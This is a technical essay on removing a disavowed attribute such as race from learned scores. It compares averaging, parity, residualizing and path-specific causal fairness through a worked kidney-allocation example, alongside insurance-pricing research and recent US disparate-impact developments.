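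Rare combinations are also a problem. In another of their examples, with invented numbers, 133 of 157 smokers are women. The claim rate is 0.229 for smokers and 0.176 for non-smokers. After averaging over gender, the rates are 0.200 and 0.184, so about 70% of the apparent effect of smoking came from women's higher claims. However, men are 55% of all customers, so the averaged rate for smokers depends mostly on the 24 men who smoke. These men made four claims. If they had made five, the rate would be 0.223 and the estimated effect of smoking would more than double.

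The groups overlap least when the other features almost determine group membership. A blind learner then recovers nearly the whole penalty, so the correction is most needed when there is little data to support it. With enough features, the engineer has to rely on the model's assumptions about kinds of patients that don't appear in the data.

Unlike an insurer, a value learner can get around this with a survey about imaginary patients that crosses group with every other attribute, as Freedman and colleagues did with age, drinking and health. The attribute data cost nothing and invade nobody's privacy. But respondents who see race in a profile may answer more carefully than they would decide in practice, so the survey may miss the bias that affects their other choices.

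The choice of P* makes little difference in the kidney example, because the penalty is the same for healthy and ill patients. Putting all the weight on group 0 would give scores of 0.6 and 0.3 instead of 0.5 and 0.2, which raises every score by 0.1 and leaves the ranking unchanged. The choice would matter more if people had added 0.4 for good health in group 0 but only 0.2 in group 1. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it means that health has no single effect of its own. Weighting the groups equally would make health worth 0.30. If group 1 were only a tenth of the population, weighting the groups by population share would make health worth 0.38, and the gap in average scores would be 0.152 instead of 0.12.

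Women were 45% of the simulated insurance customers, and Lindholm and colleagues used that share as the weight. Everyone aged 20 to 40, including the men, therefore pays 45% of a woman's expected childbirth costs, and a different weight would have changed what the young men pay.

Researchers justify their weights in different ways. Lindholm and colleagues favor population shares, which have a causal interpretation if the attribute influences both the other features and the outcome, and no unmeasured variable influences both. They also allow an insurer to adjust the weights until total premiums cover total claims. For the 589 customers in the smoking example, this raises the weight on women from 44.8% to 48.3%. Žliobaitė and colleagues use the midpoint, which gives the two sexes equal weight, because they assume the bias helps about as many men as it harms women. A value learner has no claims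 to cover, and past bias may not have been symmetrical. Its designer might instead ask people which group they treated correctly. If they say they judged group 0 on its merits and were unfair to group 1, all the weight should go on group 0.

### When the attribute is missing or private

The finished score does not use a patient's group, but the engineer needs to know the patients' groups in the training data. The method can therefore conflict with efforts to keep such information hidden. Lindholm and colleagues note that customers may find an insurer's questions about religion or sexual orientation intrusive, and that some may not answer truthfully. Prince and Schwarcz list mandatory collection of such data among their possible remedies for proxy discrimination. Another is to require models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables, as averaging tries to do.

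The data on group membership can be incomplete. In a follow-up, *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices* (2022), Lindholm and colleagues designed a neural network that takes only the permitted features as input and produces a separate price for each group. It also learns to predict the group of customers who have not disclosed it, so their records still contribute to training. On synthetic data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network when every customer's group was known. When the group was missing for many customers, it did much better than a network trained only on the complete records.

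*Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) considers an attribute that is available only with deliberate errors. Under randomized response, each record shows the person's true group with probability π and a wrong one otherwise, so no single record proves which group a person belongs to. A trusted third party holds these noisy labels. The insurer sends the third party the other features and the claims, and gets back the averaged prices.

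Treating the noisy labels as correct would defeat much of the purpose. Suppose that 80% of the group labels in the kidney example are right and the engineer averages over them anyway. Among patients without other illness, those labeled group 0 would have an average past score of 0.578 and those labeled group 1 an average of 0.467, so the penalty would appear to be 0.111 instead of 0.2. The weight on health would be 0.357, which would leave more than two thirds of the distortion in place.

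If π is known, the third party can undo the mixing. Zhang and colleagues fit a separate model for each group and reweight the records so that the errors cancel out on average. With two groups, a record has a weight of π / (2π − 1) in the model for the group on its label and a smaller, negative weight in the other. The positive weight is 1.125 when 90% of labels are right, 1.33 at 80% and 1.75 at 70%, and it grows without limit as that share approaches 50%. Larger weights make the estimates less stable. In their simulation, accuracy fell slightly between 90% and 80% and more sharply between 80% and 70%.

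If π is unknown, it has to be estimated from the data. Zhang and colleagues look for people whose other features identify their group with certainty and check how often the labels agree. Underestimating π does more harm than overestimating it, especially when the labels are already poor. When they tried the method on the records of 1,338 people with US health insurance, the estimates were too low at all three noise levels they tested. The method also needs features that identify some people's group with certainty, and averaging has no data to work with for those people.

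### The gap that remains

Someone who judges a learner by its results will object that the correction stopped too early, because a gap of 0.12 remains and patients in group 1 are still less likely to get a kidney.

Those who would keep health can reply that the alternatives are worse by people's own standards. If a score depends on health alone, the gap is 0.4 times the weight on health, so closing it means ignoring health. If the score may also use the group, the designer can close the gap by adding 0.12 to the score of everyone in group 1. But then a patient in group 1 would rank above an equally healthy patient in group 0 because of their groups, which people said should not count. Those who would keep health can also argue that it is better to address unequal illness by improving health care before patients reach the waiting list, although the designer of an allocation system usually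 cannot do that.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, make a related point with an artificial insurance market. Expected claims depend on one permitted feature, and the protected attribute adds no information about claims once the permitted features are known. A price based on that feature involves no proxy discrimination. Yet at an insurer where the feature has a correlation of 0.1 with the attribute, this price violates parity. It also fails the two other most popular tests of group fairness, which compare prices among people with the same claims and claims among people with the same price. A competitor whose customers show no such correlation could charge the same price and satisfy parity. Similarly, a parity rule for kidneys could let health count in a region where the groups are equally ill but not in one where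 they are not, and nobody who endorsed health attached that condition.

The insurance argument applies only partly to kidney allocation. An insurer can check its prices against claims, but a kidney score can be checked only against people's judgments. Lindholm and colleagues also say their correction does not attempt to address historical or current injustice, and in *What is fair?* (2024) they treat proxy discrimination and demographic disparities as separate issues. That separation supports setting the weight on health at 0.30, but it does not make the remaining 0.12 fair. The defense of the 0.12 rests on people's endorsement of health, which is weaker if they gave it without knowing that the groups differ in health or why. Someone who learns that group 1 is sicker because it has had worse medical care may or may not still want health to count.

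## The case for removing what the factor reveals about the attribute

People who say that race should not count may mean that a patient's race should make no difference to the chance of getting a kidney, not just that the program should have no field for race. The averaged score from the previous section, 0.5 for healthy patients (those with no other major illness) and 0.2 for the rest, does not achieve this. If a program ranks patients by that score and breaks ties by lot, group 0 will get two thirds of the kidneys until every healthy patient has one, although it makes up only half of the patients. Someone who objected to group 1 coming second when the ranking used race directly may object just as much when group 1 still comes second because of health.

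On this reading, disavowing an attribute commits people to parity. They can still think health is a good reason to prefer one patient to another. They object to what happens when a program applies that reason to a whole population, an effect that someone comparing two patients at a time never sees.

### Rules that deepen a group's disadvantage

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, argues that inequality does extra harm when it follows race or another socially visible identity, and that accurate selection on merit reproduces such patterns. For example, if employers expect members of a group to be less skilled, those members have less reason to acquire skills, which then confirms the expectation. Where social networks are segregated, one person's bad outcome also reduces the opportunities of relatives and neighbors. And when a group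 is stigmatized, the rest of society tends to treat its disadvantages as normal. The same degree of inequality would not have these effects if it were unrelated to race.

The argument doesn't assume biased data. Even an omniscient employer who hired exactly the people who would perform best would hire fewer from groups that had worse opportunities in the past. Real predictions add to the problem, because the strong performers in a disadvantaged group tend to have less in common with other strong performers and are harder to spot in advance. Eidelson also thinks the case for changing the pattern would be just as strong if it had arisen innocently.

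The consequences of reducing a disparity still matter. Suppose a bank relaxes its criteria so that more Black applicants get mortgages, and many of the new borrowers then lose their homes. Eidelson accepts that the original criteria might be better, despite the greater disparity. The same reasoning would count against a kidney rule that reached parity by giving transplants to patients too ill to benefit. The argument also fits jobs and loans better than kidneys, because a transplant doesn't lead to further opportunities in the same way. However, a group that gets fewer transplants may stay sicker, and the rule that gave it fewer would then rank it low again.

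### Compounding earlier injustice

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, looks instead at how people came to be disadvantaged. In Hellman's account, a decision-maker compounds an injustice by using it, or its immediate effects, as a reason for a decision that leaves the victim even worse off. For example, a life insurer does this by charging Amy more because she is a victim of domestic abuse. The price is accurate, since Amy is more likely to die in the coming year, but the abuse now costs her money as well. An employer who considers only skills also compounds an injustice by turning down Aliyah, who lacks the necessary skills because her schools were underfunded.

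Choosing different features may not help. Darnell has a low income because employers discriminated against him. A lender might replace income with credit history, health and marital status, but the same discrimination may have affected all three.

The kidney example fits this account if group 1 is sicker because it has had worse medical care. Ranking its ill patients lower would then add to the harm they have already suffered by reducing their chance of a transplant. More accurate data would not solve this, because the patients really are ill. Hellman distinguishes injustice that makes data wrong, such as biased performance reviews, from injustice that data record correctly. The past penalty on group 1 resembles the biased reviews, while the remaining gap of 0.12 would come from the second kind of injustice.

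The idea has a legal precedent in a 1969 case in which a federal appeals court prohibited a seniority system that effectively kept Black workers out of a company's better-paid jobs. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017) builds on this case.

Hellman claims only that compounding an injustice is a reason against a decision, and other reasons can outweigh it. Hellman thinks it is strong enough to stop the insurer from charging Amy more. In hiring, it may help only candidates who are slightly less qualified than their competitors. A decision-maker doesn't need to be certain that past injustice is the explanation, but the reason is weaker when that is less likely.

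Eidelson doubts that compounding is a separate wrong. Much of the sympathy for Amy could come from a general concern for people who are already badly off through no fault of their own, and that concern applies equally to victims of bad luck. If so, ill patients in both groups have the same claim, which is a reason to give health less weight for everyone. Doing so would narrow the gap between the groups only as a side effect.

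### Dropping health or subtracting its group average

The crudest way to reach parity is to drop health from the model. If health was the only factor in the score, all patients then tie and a lottery decides.

A more careful method keeps the differences in health within each group and removes the difference between groups. The engineer subtracts the group's average from each patient's value of x:

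r = x − E[x|a].

Statisticians call r a residual and the procedure residualizing. In group 0, where 80% of patients are healthy, r is 0.2 for a healthy patient and −0.8 for an ill one. In group 1, where 40% are healthy, the values are 0.6 and −0.4. Because r is uncorrelated with group, a learner that fits the past scores to r alone gives it a weight of 0.3, which is health's own effect. The fitted score starts from the average past score, 0.38:

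score = 0.38 + 0.3r.

| Patient | Group averaged out | Group average subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, no other major illness | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Group 0, other major illness | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Group 1, no other major illness | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Group 1, other major illness | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Average in group 0 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Average in group 1 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

The gap is now 0, but equally healthy patients get different priority depending on their group. A healthy patient scores 0.56 in group 1 and 0.44 in group 0, which is the 0.12 bonus for group 1 considered in the previous section. If each year on the waiting list is worth 0.05, the bonus equals 2.4 years of waiting. The program also has to read each patient's group at decision time to subtract the right average.

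Equal average scores do not guarantee equal numbers of transplants either. If there are enough kidneys for a fifth of the patients, group 1 gets every kidney because its healthy members now rank first. If there are enough for three fifths, every healthy patient gets one, and group 0 again receives twice as many as group 1.

Hellman's argument supports a different distribution of the extra priority. Subtracting averages helps healthy members of group 1 as much as ill ones, even though the healthy members have no illness that could count against them. Suppose worse medical care explains the whole difference in illness rates between the groups. Without it, 20% of group 1 would be ill instead of 60%, so it accounts for two thirds of the illness in that group. A designer could restore two thirds of the 0.3 that each ill patient in group 1 loses for being ill, which raises their score from 0.2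 to 0.4. The average in group 1 is then 0.44, the same as in group 0. Healthy patients in both groups stay at 0.5, but ill patients' scores now depend on their group.

### Making the group unpredictable

Residualizing removes the correlation between health and group, but in the example it makes the group much easier to identify than it was from the original health record. Each of the four kinds of patient has a different value of r, so anyone who sees a value of 0.6 knows that the patient belongs to group 1. A linear predictor could not use r to identify the group, but a more flexible model could, and might treat the groups differently again.

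In representation learning, engineers try to remove everything a predictor could use to infer a patient's group. One neural network recodes each patient's record as a new set of numbers, called a representation. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the patient's group from those numbers. Engineers train the first network to keep the information the main task needs while making the adversary fail. They need group labels for training, but the finished system can work without them.

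Suppose the only feature is whether a patient is healthy. It reveals nothing about group only if health is equally common in both groups. A program could arrange this by recording a random half of group 0's healthy patients as ill, so that 40% of each group counts as healthy. That discards true information about those patients and requires the program to know who belongs to group 0. If the program has only x as input, it can hide the group completely only by treating everyone alike. A network with many features has more options, because some features may carry information about health without revealing the group.

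Sharma's adjuster alters one feature at a time. It calculates a correction for each person from the other features in the model:

adjusted feature = original feature + g(other features).

The function g is a trained model. Training rewards it for lowering the group's highest share in any region of the feature, which is what Sharma's test measures, and penalizes it for large corrections. To illustrate the aim, Sharma suggests that a lender could trim the length of applicants' credit histories, which helps predict repayment but can reveal age. The trimmed feature would keep some of its predictive value.

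Sharma tested the adjuster on artificial data in which the group made up 20% of the population. Three versions of a feature failed the test at B = 19, with highest shares between 83% and 95%. Adjustment lowered these shares to between 24% and 45%, and all three versions passed. When the feature was a strong predictor, the adjusted version kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy that the original had added to the model.

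In the California census data, the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. One setting of the adjuster lowered the highest share for schooling from 29% to 16%, and schooling still added about three quarters as much accuracy as before. Adding enough random noise to lower the share only to 26% removed almost nine tenths of the accuracy that schooling had added. However, schooling added little accuracy in this task, since removing it altogether lowered the AUC only from 0.896 to 0.887.

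The adjuster limits what one feature reveals about the attribute, but it is not designed to equalize results. At B = 19, health passes the test without adjustment, so the gap of 0.12 would remain. Sharma treats unequal results as a separate problem that needs its own methods.

### Why parity conflicts with averaging

Averaging out the attribute and enforcing parity are two corrections for a disavowed attribute, but in general no score can satisfy both. For example, in the artificial insurance market from Lindholm and colleagues described earlier, the price equals one permitted feature, X₁, and has no proxy effects, yet it fails three tests of group fairness. A second permitted feature, X₂, affects only how widely claims vary. The protected attribute, D, has a correlation of 0.1 with X₁ and 0.9 with X₂.

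| Test | What it requires | Why the price fails |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The price is independent of D | The price has a correlation of 0.1 with D |
| Equalized odds | Among customers with the same claims, the price is independent of D | Among customers with zero claims, the variance of the price is 0.604, but it is 0.520 for those with an average value of D |
| Predictive parity | Among customers with the same price, claims are independent of D | D helps to predict X₂, and therefore how widely claims vary |

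Only parity applies directly to a value learner, because the other two tests need data on later claims.

Lindholm and colleagues conclude that an insurer in this position could satisfy parity only by charging everyone the same price. That would be true if the price could depend only on X₁, but their model also allows a price based on 0.9X₁ − 0.1X₂. This combination has no correlation with D, because 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9 cancel. Since X₁, X₂ and D are jointly normal, it is also independent of D, so the price would satisfy parity. It would lose almost no accuracy, because the combination's correlation with X₁ is 0.99. However, the price would depend on X₂, which has no effect on expected claims and is in the formula only because it reveals D. This is proxy use, although it cancels a difference between groups instead of creating one.

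The home addresses in the kidney example could be used the same way. Since 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 live in the north of the city, a bonus of 0.15 for northern patients would close the gap of 0.12 without using anyone's group. But patients would then get priority for where they live, which nobody endorsed. The bonus would also go to a tenth of group 0 and miss a tenth of group 1.

Averaging gives each factor a weight equal to its own effect, regardless of the gap this leaves between groups. Parity requires a gap of zero, even if reaching it means changing those weights or adding bonuses. A designer cannot rely on satisfying both, because that is possible only if the groups do not differ in the factors that count or their differences happen to cancel.

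### Objections and replies

People who want kidneys to go to the patients who will live longest can object that parity wastes information about health. The loss is small in the example. After subtraction, healthy patients all score at least 0.44 and ill patients at most 0.26, so group affects the order only among equally healthy patients. With a finer measure of health, the bonus would also lift some sicker patients above healthier ones.

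Comparing people with their own group sometimes adds information. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of the waist-to-hip ratio, which European insurance guidelines mention as useful for predicting health. The ratio varies with gender, age and race, and among women with the number of children they have had, so the same value can mean different things for different people. This reply helps in the kidney example only if "no other major illness" also means something different in each group, for instance because doctors fail to diagnose illness in one of them.

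Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, objects to the focus on group averages because they don't show how benefits and harms fall within each group. Anyone who thinks unequal averages are unjust in themselves also faces the leveling-down objection. They must see something good in closing a gap by making some people worse off and nobody better off, such as by leaving kidneys unused so that both groups get equally few. Eidelson avoids this objection by valuing a smaller gap for its effects on people's lives.

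For a value learner, the most serious objection is still that subtraction uses the attribute people disavowed. New Haven faced this problem in *Ricci v. DeStefano* when it threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *What is Indirect Discrimination?*, white firefighters who had done well sued, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that the city had discriminated by race.

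Defenders of parity can reply that people who reject race as a criterion may be thinking of its use against a disadvantaged group. Eidelson thinks bans on direct discrimination, bans on unjustified unequal results, and affirmative action all serve partly to weaken racial patterns of inequality. Hellman thinks explicit racial classification is more likely to demean people than a neutral rule with unequal effects, but a bonus that offsets earlier injustice might not demean anyone. Participants in Freedman and colleagues' study said only which attributes should and should not count, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would accept such a bonus.

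### Unequal results in US law

US law has traditionally taken a position between parity and indifference to unequal results. Under disparate impact doctrine, a policy can be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the steps in such a case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. The plaintiff first shows that a specific policy causes a significant statistical disparity. The employer can then show that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

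By analogy, a transplant program could defend its use of health on medical grounds even though the groups fare unequally. The blind learner would be harder to defend, because the averaged score also uses health and leaves a smaller gap between the groups. Hellman sees the business necessity requirement as a way to weed out policies that compound injustice without a strong enough reason.

Federal agencies moved away from disparate impact doctrine in 2026. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) employment guidelines were unconstitutional because they allowed liability for unequal effects alone. It argued that the law covers only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and that an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose.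 By October, the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Department of Health and Human Services made the change closest to kidney allocation. Its new rule drops disparate impact from its enforcement of Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers federally funded programs, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).

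But the agencies cannot repeal the statute. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Civil Rights Act's disparate-impact provisions still protect workers, including from unfair screening by AI. The Supreme Court is due to consider the role of disparate-impact evidence in a dispute over school admissions, and Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the decision could also affect employment law.

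## The case for separating acceptable from unacceptable causal routes

Keeping health at its own effect leaves the full 0.12 gap between the groups' average scores, while parity closes it. Neither answer depends on why the groups differ in health. Suppose group 1 is sicker partly because its members are older and partly because they have had worse medical care. Someone could accept lower scores that result from age and still object to lower scores that result from poor care. A value learner that followed this judgment would close only part of the gap.

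Researchers often illustrate the idea with the Berkeley admissions case described earlier. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa (2019) draws two causal routes from an applicant's gender to the admissions decision. One is a direct arrow, which would mean the university treats equally qualified men and women applying to the same department differently. The other passes through the applicant's choice of department, and Chiappa does not consider this route unfair on the university's part.

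### Definitions of causal fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed a strict definition in 2017, counterfactual fairness, which rejects every route from the attribute to the decision. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, write it as

E[D(a′) | X] = E[D | X].

D is the decision, X is the person's record (including their group), and D(a′) is the decision the person would have received as a member of group a′. Among patients with the same record, the share who get a kidney must equal the share who would get one if they had belonged to the other group and had whatever health would have resulted.

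Also in 2017, Kilbertus and colleagues let people exempt certain features. A resolving variable is a feature that the attribute influences in a way people accept, such as the choice of department. A proxy, in their sense, is a feature that the attribute influences and that people do not accept as grounds for the decision. Setting a proxy to a different value should leave the decision unchanged:

P(D | do(proxy = p)) = P(D | do(proxy = p′)),

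where "do" stands for an intervention. These labels apply to whole features. If health is a resolving variable, the gap of 0.12 stays, and if it is a proxy, the learner has to ignore it. Neither label suits someone who accepts one cause of ill health and rejects another.

Nabi and Shpitser (2018) therefore judged routes instead of features. They could draw on Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, who had shown how to define the effect that travels along chosen routes without holding anything fixed on the others. If π is the set of rejected routes and Y is the score, the path-specific effect is

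PSE = E[Y(a = 1 on π, a = 0 elsewhere)] − E[Y(a = 0 everywhere)].

The first term is the average score if everyone were treated as group 1 along the rejected routes and as group 0 along the rest. Nabi and Shpitser train a model while keeping the effect along the rejected routes close to zero.

An average of zero can hide gains for some people and losses for others. Path-specific counterfactual fairness applies the test to each person. In Chiappa's words, a decision is fair if it "coincides with the one that would have been taken" had the attribute been different along the unfair routes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, state a general version, which for scores reads

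E[Y(a = 1 on π, a = 0 elsewhere) | o] − E[Y(a = 0 everywhere) | o] = 0,

where o is whatever we know about the person. Most earlier definitions are special cases. If o is the full record and π contains every route, this is counterfactual fairness. If o is empty, it is Nabi and Shpitser's average. Wu and colleagues also allow a small tolerance, which they set at 0.1 in their experiments.

### Resetting the attribute along rejected routes

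Chiappa's method for making such decisions is easiest to follow with a numerical measure of health. Suppose worse access to care lowers the health of everyone in group 1 by 10 points:

health = 70 − 10a + ε.

Here ε stands for everything else that affects a patient's health, which the program cannot observe directly. Take a patient in group 1 with a health of 55. A typical member of group 1 has a health of 60, so the program infers that this patient's ε is −5. It then resets a from 1 to 0 along the rejected route and recomputes the patient's health as 70 − 5 = 65. If health affects other features, such as how far the patient can walk, it recomputes those too, again keeping what is particular to this patient. Finally, it predicts the score from the corrected record.

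The corrected record still shows that this patient is 5 points sicker than typical. Nabi and Shpitser's method loses this information because it averages over every feature on a rejected route. Kilbertus and colleagues' constraint cancels the feature out of the prediction.

Chiappa compared the methods on the Adult census data, predicting who earned more than $50,000. The rejected routes were the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status. A model with no correction was right 82.7% of the time. Nabi and Shpitser's method was right only 73.8% of the time, even when its constraint was too loose to have any effect. The loss therefore came from discarding information, not from the fairness requirement.

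If the assumed equations are wrong, some of the attribute's influence ends up in ε, and the program then carries it into the corrected record. Chiappa therefore penalized the model for inferring different distributions of ε for men and women. The accuracy of Chiappa's own method ranged from 81.2% to 73.4%, depending on the strength of this penalty. At about 78% accuracy, the two distributions looked similar, and Chiappa took this as the accuracy of a fair model. On a smaller dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, accuracy stayed at 76.0% however strong the penalty was.

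These figures show how much accuracy the correction loses, but they cannot confirm that it is right, since nobody observes the income a woman would have had as a man. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, an earlier version of the paper, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) came closer to a real test by taking data on 4,526 Berkeley applicants and altering the decisions to favor men within departments. A model that used both sex and department predicted the altered decisions with 71.6% accuracy. A model that used only department, which was the fair target, reached 67.9%, and their method reached 67.1%. This was an easy case because the only rejected route was the direct one and the department needed no correction.

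### Two routes in the kidney example

The kidney example is harder because the rejected route runs through health. The averaged scores are 0.5 for healthy patients and 0.2 for ill ones in both groups. Suppose half of the 40-point difference in health between the groups comes from unequal access to care, which people reject, and half from their different mix of ages, which people accept.

With group 0's access to care, 60% of group 1 would be healthy instead of 40%. Health is now a yes-or-no factor, so the program can't work out exactly what each patient's health would have been. If better access never harms anyone's health, though, all the healthy patients in group 1 would still be healthy, and the extra 20 points would come from the 60% who are ill. A third of the ill patients would therefore have been healthy. The records don't show which third, so each ill patient in group 1 gets the expected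 score:

1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.3.

The average in group 1 rises from 0.32 to 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38. Group 0 stays at 0.44, so the gap falls from 0.12 to 0.06.

Belonging to a different group would not change anyone's age, so the difference in age between the groups may be a mere correlation, for instance because group 1's families moved to the city earlier. Plečko and Bareinboim treat age this way in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*. The correction leaves age alone, so the gap is 0.06 whether or not group membership affects age. But a designer who reset every causal route, as counterfactual fairness demands, would close the gap completely if there were an arrow from group to age and would leave it at 0.06 if there were not.

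### Actual and counterfactual health

The corrected score gives some ill patients credit for health they don't have. Whether this makes sense depends on why people endorsed health. If they see good health as a point in a patient's favor, they might discount the effects of poor care, as a university might make allowances for an applicant from a bad school. But if they endorsed health because healthier patients live longer with a transplant, only the patient's actual health matters, since an illness shortens a patient's life whether it came from poor care or bad luck.

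If the score depends on health alone, the correction loses no years of life. It ranks all the healthy patients first, then the ill patients in group 1, then the ill patients in group 0, so it changes the order only among people who are equally ill. For the same reason, it may achieve very little. It halves the gap in average scores, but until every healthy patient has a kidney, the same patients get kidneys as before, and group 0 still gets two thirds of them.

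The correction matters more when health competes with another factor. If each year on the waiting list is worth 0.05, an ill patient in group 1 must now have waited four years longer than a healthy patient, instead of six, to rank equally. Some kidneys will then go to people who benefit less from them.

A designer could avoid mixing the two concerns by predicting each patient's benefit from actual health and adding a separate, visible priority for patients whom poor access has harmed. People could then say how many years of life they would give up for this priority. It could also depend on a patient's own history of care, so that an ill patient in group 0 who had never had a regular doctor would qualify too. This would fit better than a correction based on group, because people objected to unequal access.

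### What the data can identify

The score of 0.3 depends on the assumption that better access never harms health. Without that assumption, Wu and colleagues list every way a person could respond to a cause. For access, there are four: healthy either way, ill either way, healthy only with good access, and healthy only with poor access. The last can happen because more care can mean more unnecessary treatment.

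Let r be the share of group 1 who are healthy only with poor access. With poor access, 40% of the group is healthy, and with good access 60% would be, so the share who are healthy only with good access must be 0.2 + r. The data are consistent with any r from 0 to 0.4. At r = 0, ill patients in group 1 score 0.3 and healthy ones 0.5. At r = 0.4, good access would have made every ill patient healthy and every healthy patient ill, so the ill score 0.5 and the healthy 0.2. The group's average is 0.38 either way. The gap of 0.06 therefore doesn't depend on the assumption, though individual patients' scores do.

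The gap, in turn, depends on how much of the difference in health comes from access. Each 10 points that the designer attributes to access reduces the gap by 0.03. Patient records may not be enough to determine that share. Suppose a district has few clinics and its pollution makes residents ill. Patients with poor access will be sicker than others, but some would be just as sick with a clinic next door. Causal researchers call an effect like this unidentifiable, because two causal models fit the data equally well but imply different effects.

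An effect can also be unidentifiable when an accepted route and a rejected route share a step. Suppose group affects income, and income affects health through both diet and access to care. If people accept the route through diet but reject the one through access, the program has to assign each patient two incomes, one for each route. No record shows a person with two incomes, so the program can't learn from the data how the two are related.

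In such cases, Wu and colleagues use standard linear programming to compute the smallest and largest effects that any causal model consistent with the data could produce. These bounds are the tightest possible, given the causal graph. In simulated data without hidden common causes, the true effect along the chosen routes was 0.179, and their bounds were 0.177 and 0.184. An earlier method gave much wider bounds of −0.261 and 0.266. With a hidden common cause, though, Wu and colleagues' bounds for one type of person were −0.455 and 0.545, while the true effect was 0.151. An auditor with those bounds could not tell the direction of the unfairness. Since no method can narrow them without further assumptions, the remedy is better evidence, such as a trial that improves access to care and measures the change in health.

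### Business necessity and the cost of closing a route

The definitions so far require the effect along rejected routes to be zero, but they do not limit the effect along accepted routes, so a learner could exaggerate the importance of age and still satisfy them. Plečko and Bareinboim address this with a causal version of the legal defense of business necessity. Along each accepted route, the attribute's effect on the prediction must equal its effect on the real outcome.

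They applied the rule to COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for predicting reoffending. They imagined a court that accepts differences due to age and sex but rejects both the direct effect of race and its effect through a defendant's criminal record and current charge. The table divides the gap between non-white and white defendants into these parts, in percentage points.

| Source of the gap | Actual reoffending | Northpointe's predictions | Corrected predictions |
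|---|---|---|---|
| Race directly (rejected) | −0.1 | 6.0 | −0.7 |
| Criminal record and charge (rejected) | 5.1 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| Age and sex (accepted) | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

Northpointe's predictions fail on both rejected routes. The corrected predictions pass because neither of their effects along those routes differs significantly from zero. On age and sex, neither set of predictions differs significantly from actual reoffending.

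The blind learner also violates the rule. It gives health a weight of 0.383, so the age difference contributes 0.077 to the gap between the groups, compared with only 0.06 in the past scores. Access contributes another 0.077, which should be zero if people reject that route. A value learner has no later outcome, like reoffending here, to use as the standard, so its designer has to use the weight people themselves give health within each group.

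Plečko and Bareinboim show that rejecting every causal route leads to parity, while accepting every route leads to an ordinary accurate predictor, which reproduces all the differences in the real outcome. With the direct penalty already gone, the gap in the kidney example is 0.12 if people accept both age and access, 0.06 if they reject access, and 0 if they reject both.

Closing a route usually makes predictions less accurate. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) defines the increase in error from closing one more route as the path-specific excess loss. This loss can depend on which routes are already closed, so the paper averages it over every possible order. It then divides the reduction in the gap between groups by the excess loss, to compare how much fairness each route gives for the accuracy lost. The paper applies this to the effects of gender on salary predictions,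 using 2018 US census data. Closing the indirect route, which ran through family status, education and work, reduced accuracy the most. Closing the direct route gave the best ratio.

The kidney example shows the same pattern. If we measure error as the mean squared difference from past scores, removing the direct penalty adds 0.010 to the error and narrows the gap by 0.20. Correcting for access adds another 0.009 and narrows the gap by another 0.06, which is about three times as much error for each unit of narrowing. But past scores are a poor standard because they contain the penalty. The ratio would be more useful if we measured error in predicted years of life.

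### Which group to reset

The correction for access changed only group 1's patients. A designer could instead ask how healthy group 0 would have been with group 1's access. Weinberger (2022), in *Path-Specific Discrimination*, argues that these are separate questions. On this account, each direct or indirect effect is the result of letting a particular change pass along some routes and not others, so a change from Black to white and a change from white to Black have different effects. Direct and indirect effects are therefore not independent contributions that add up to the total.

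Suppose group 1's access would lower the share of healthy patients in group 0 from 80% to 60%. With that access, a quarter of group 0's healthy patients would have been ill, so a healthy patient in group 0 would score 3/4 × 0.5 + 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.425.

| Patient | No correction for access | Group 1 reset | Group 0 reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, healthy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.425 |
| Group 0, ill | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
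| Group 1, healthy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Group 1, ill | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Gap in averages | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Both corrections leave a gap of 0.06, but they help different people. If there are kidneys for a fifth of the patients, resetting group 1 gives two thirds of them to group 0. Resetting group 0 puts the healthy patients of group 1 first, and they get every kidney. The phrase "remove the effect of unequal access" doesn't specify which group to reset. One argument for resetting group 1 is that everybody should have had adequate care, so the world with good access is the right standard. Chiappa and Gillam faced a similar choice in their Berkeley test, where the planted bias had affected both sexes. They averaged over men and women instead of using either as the baseline.

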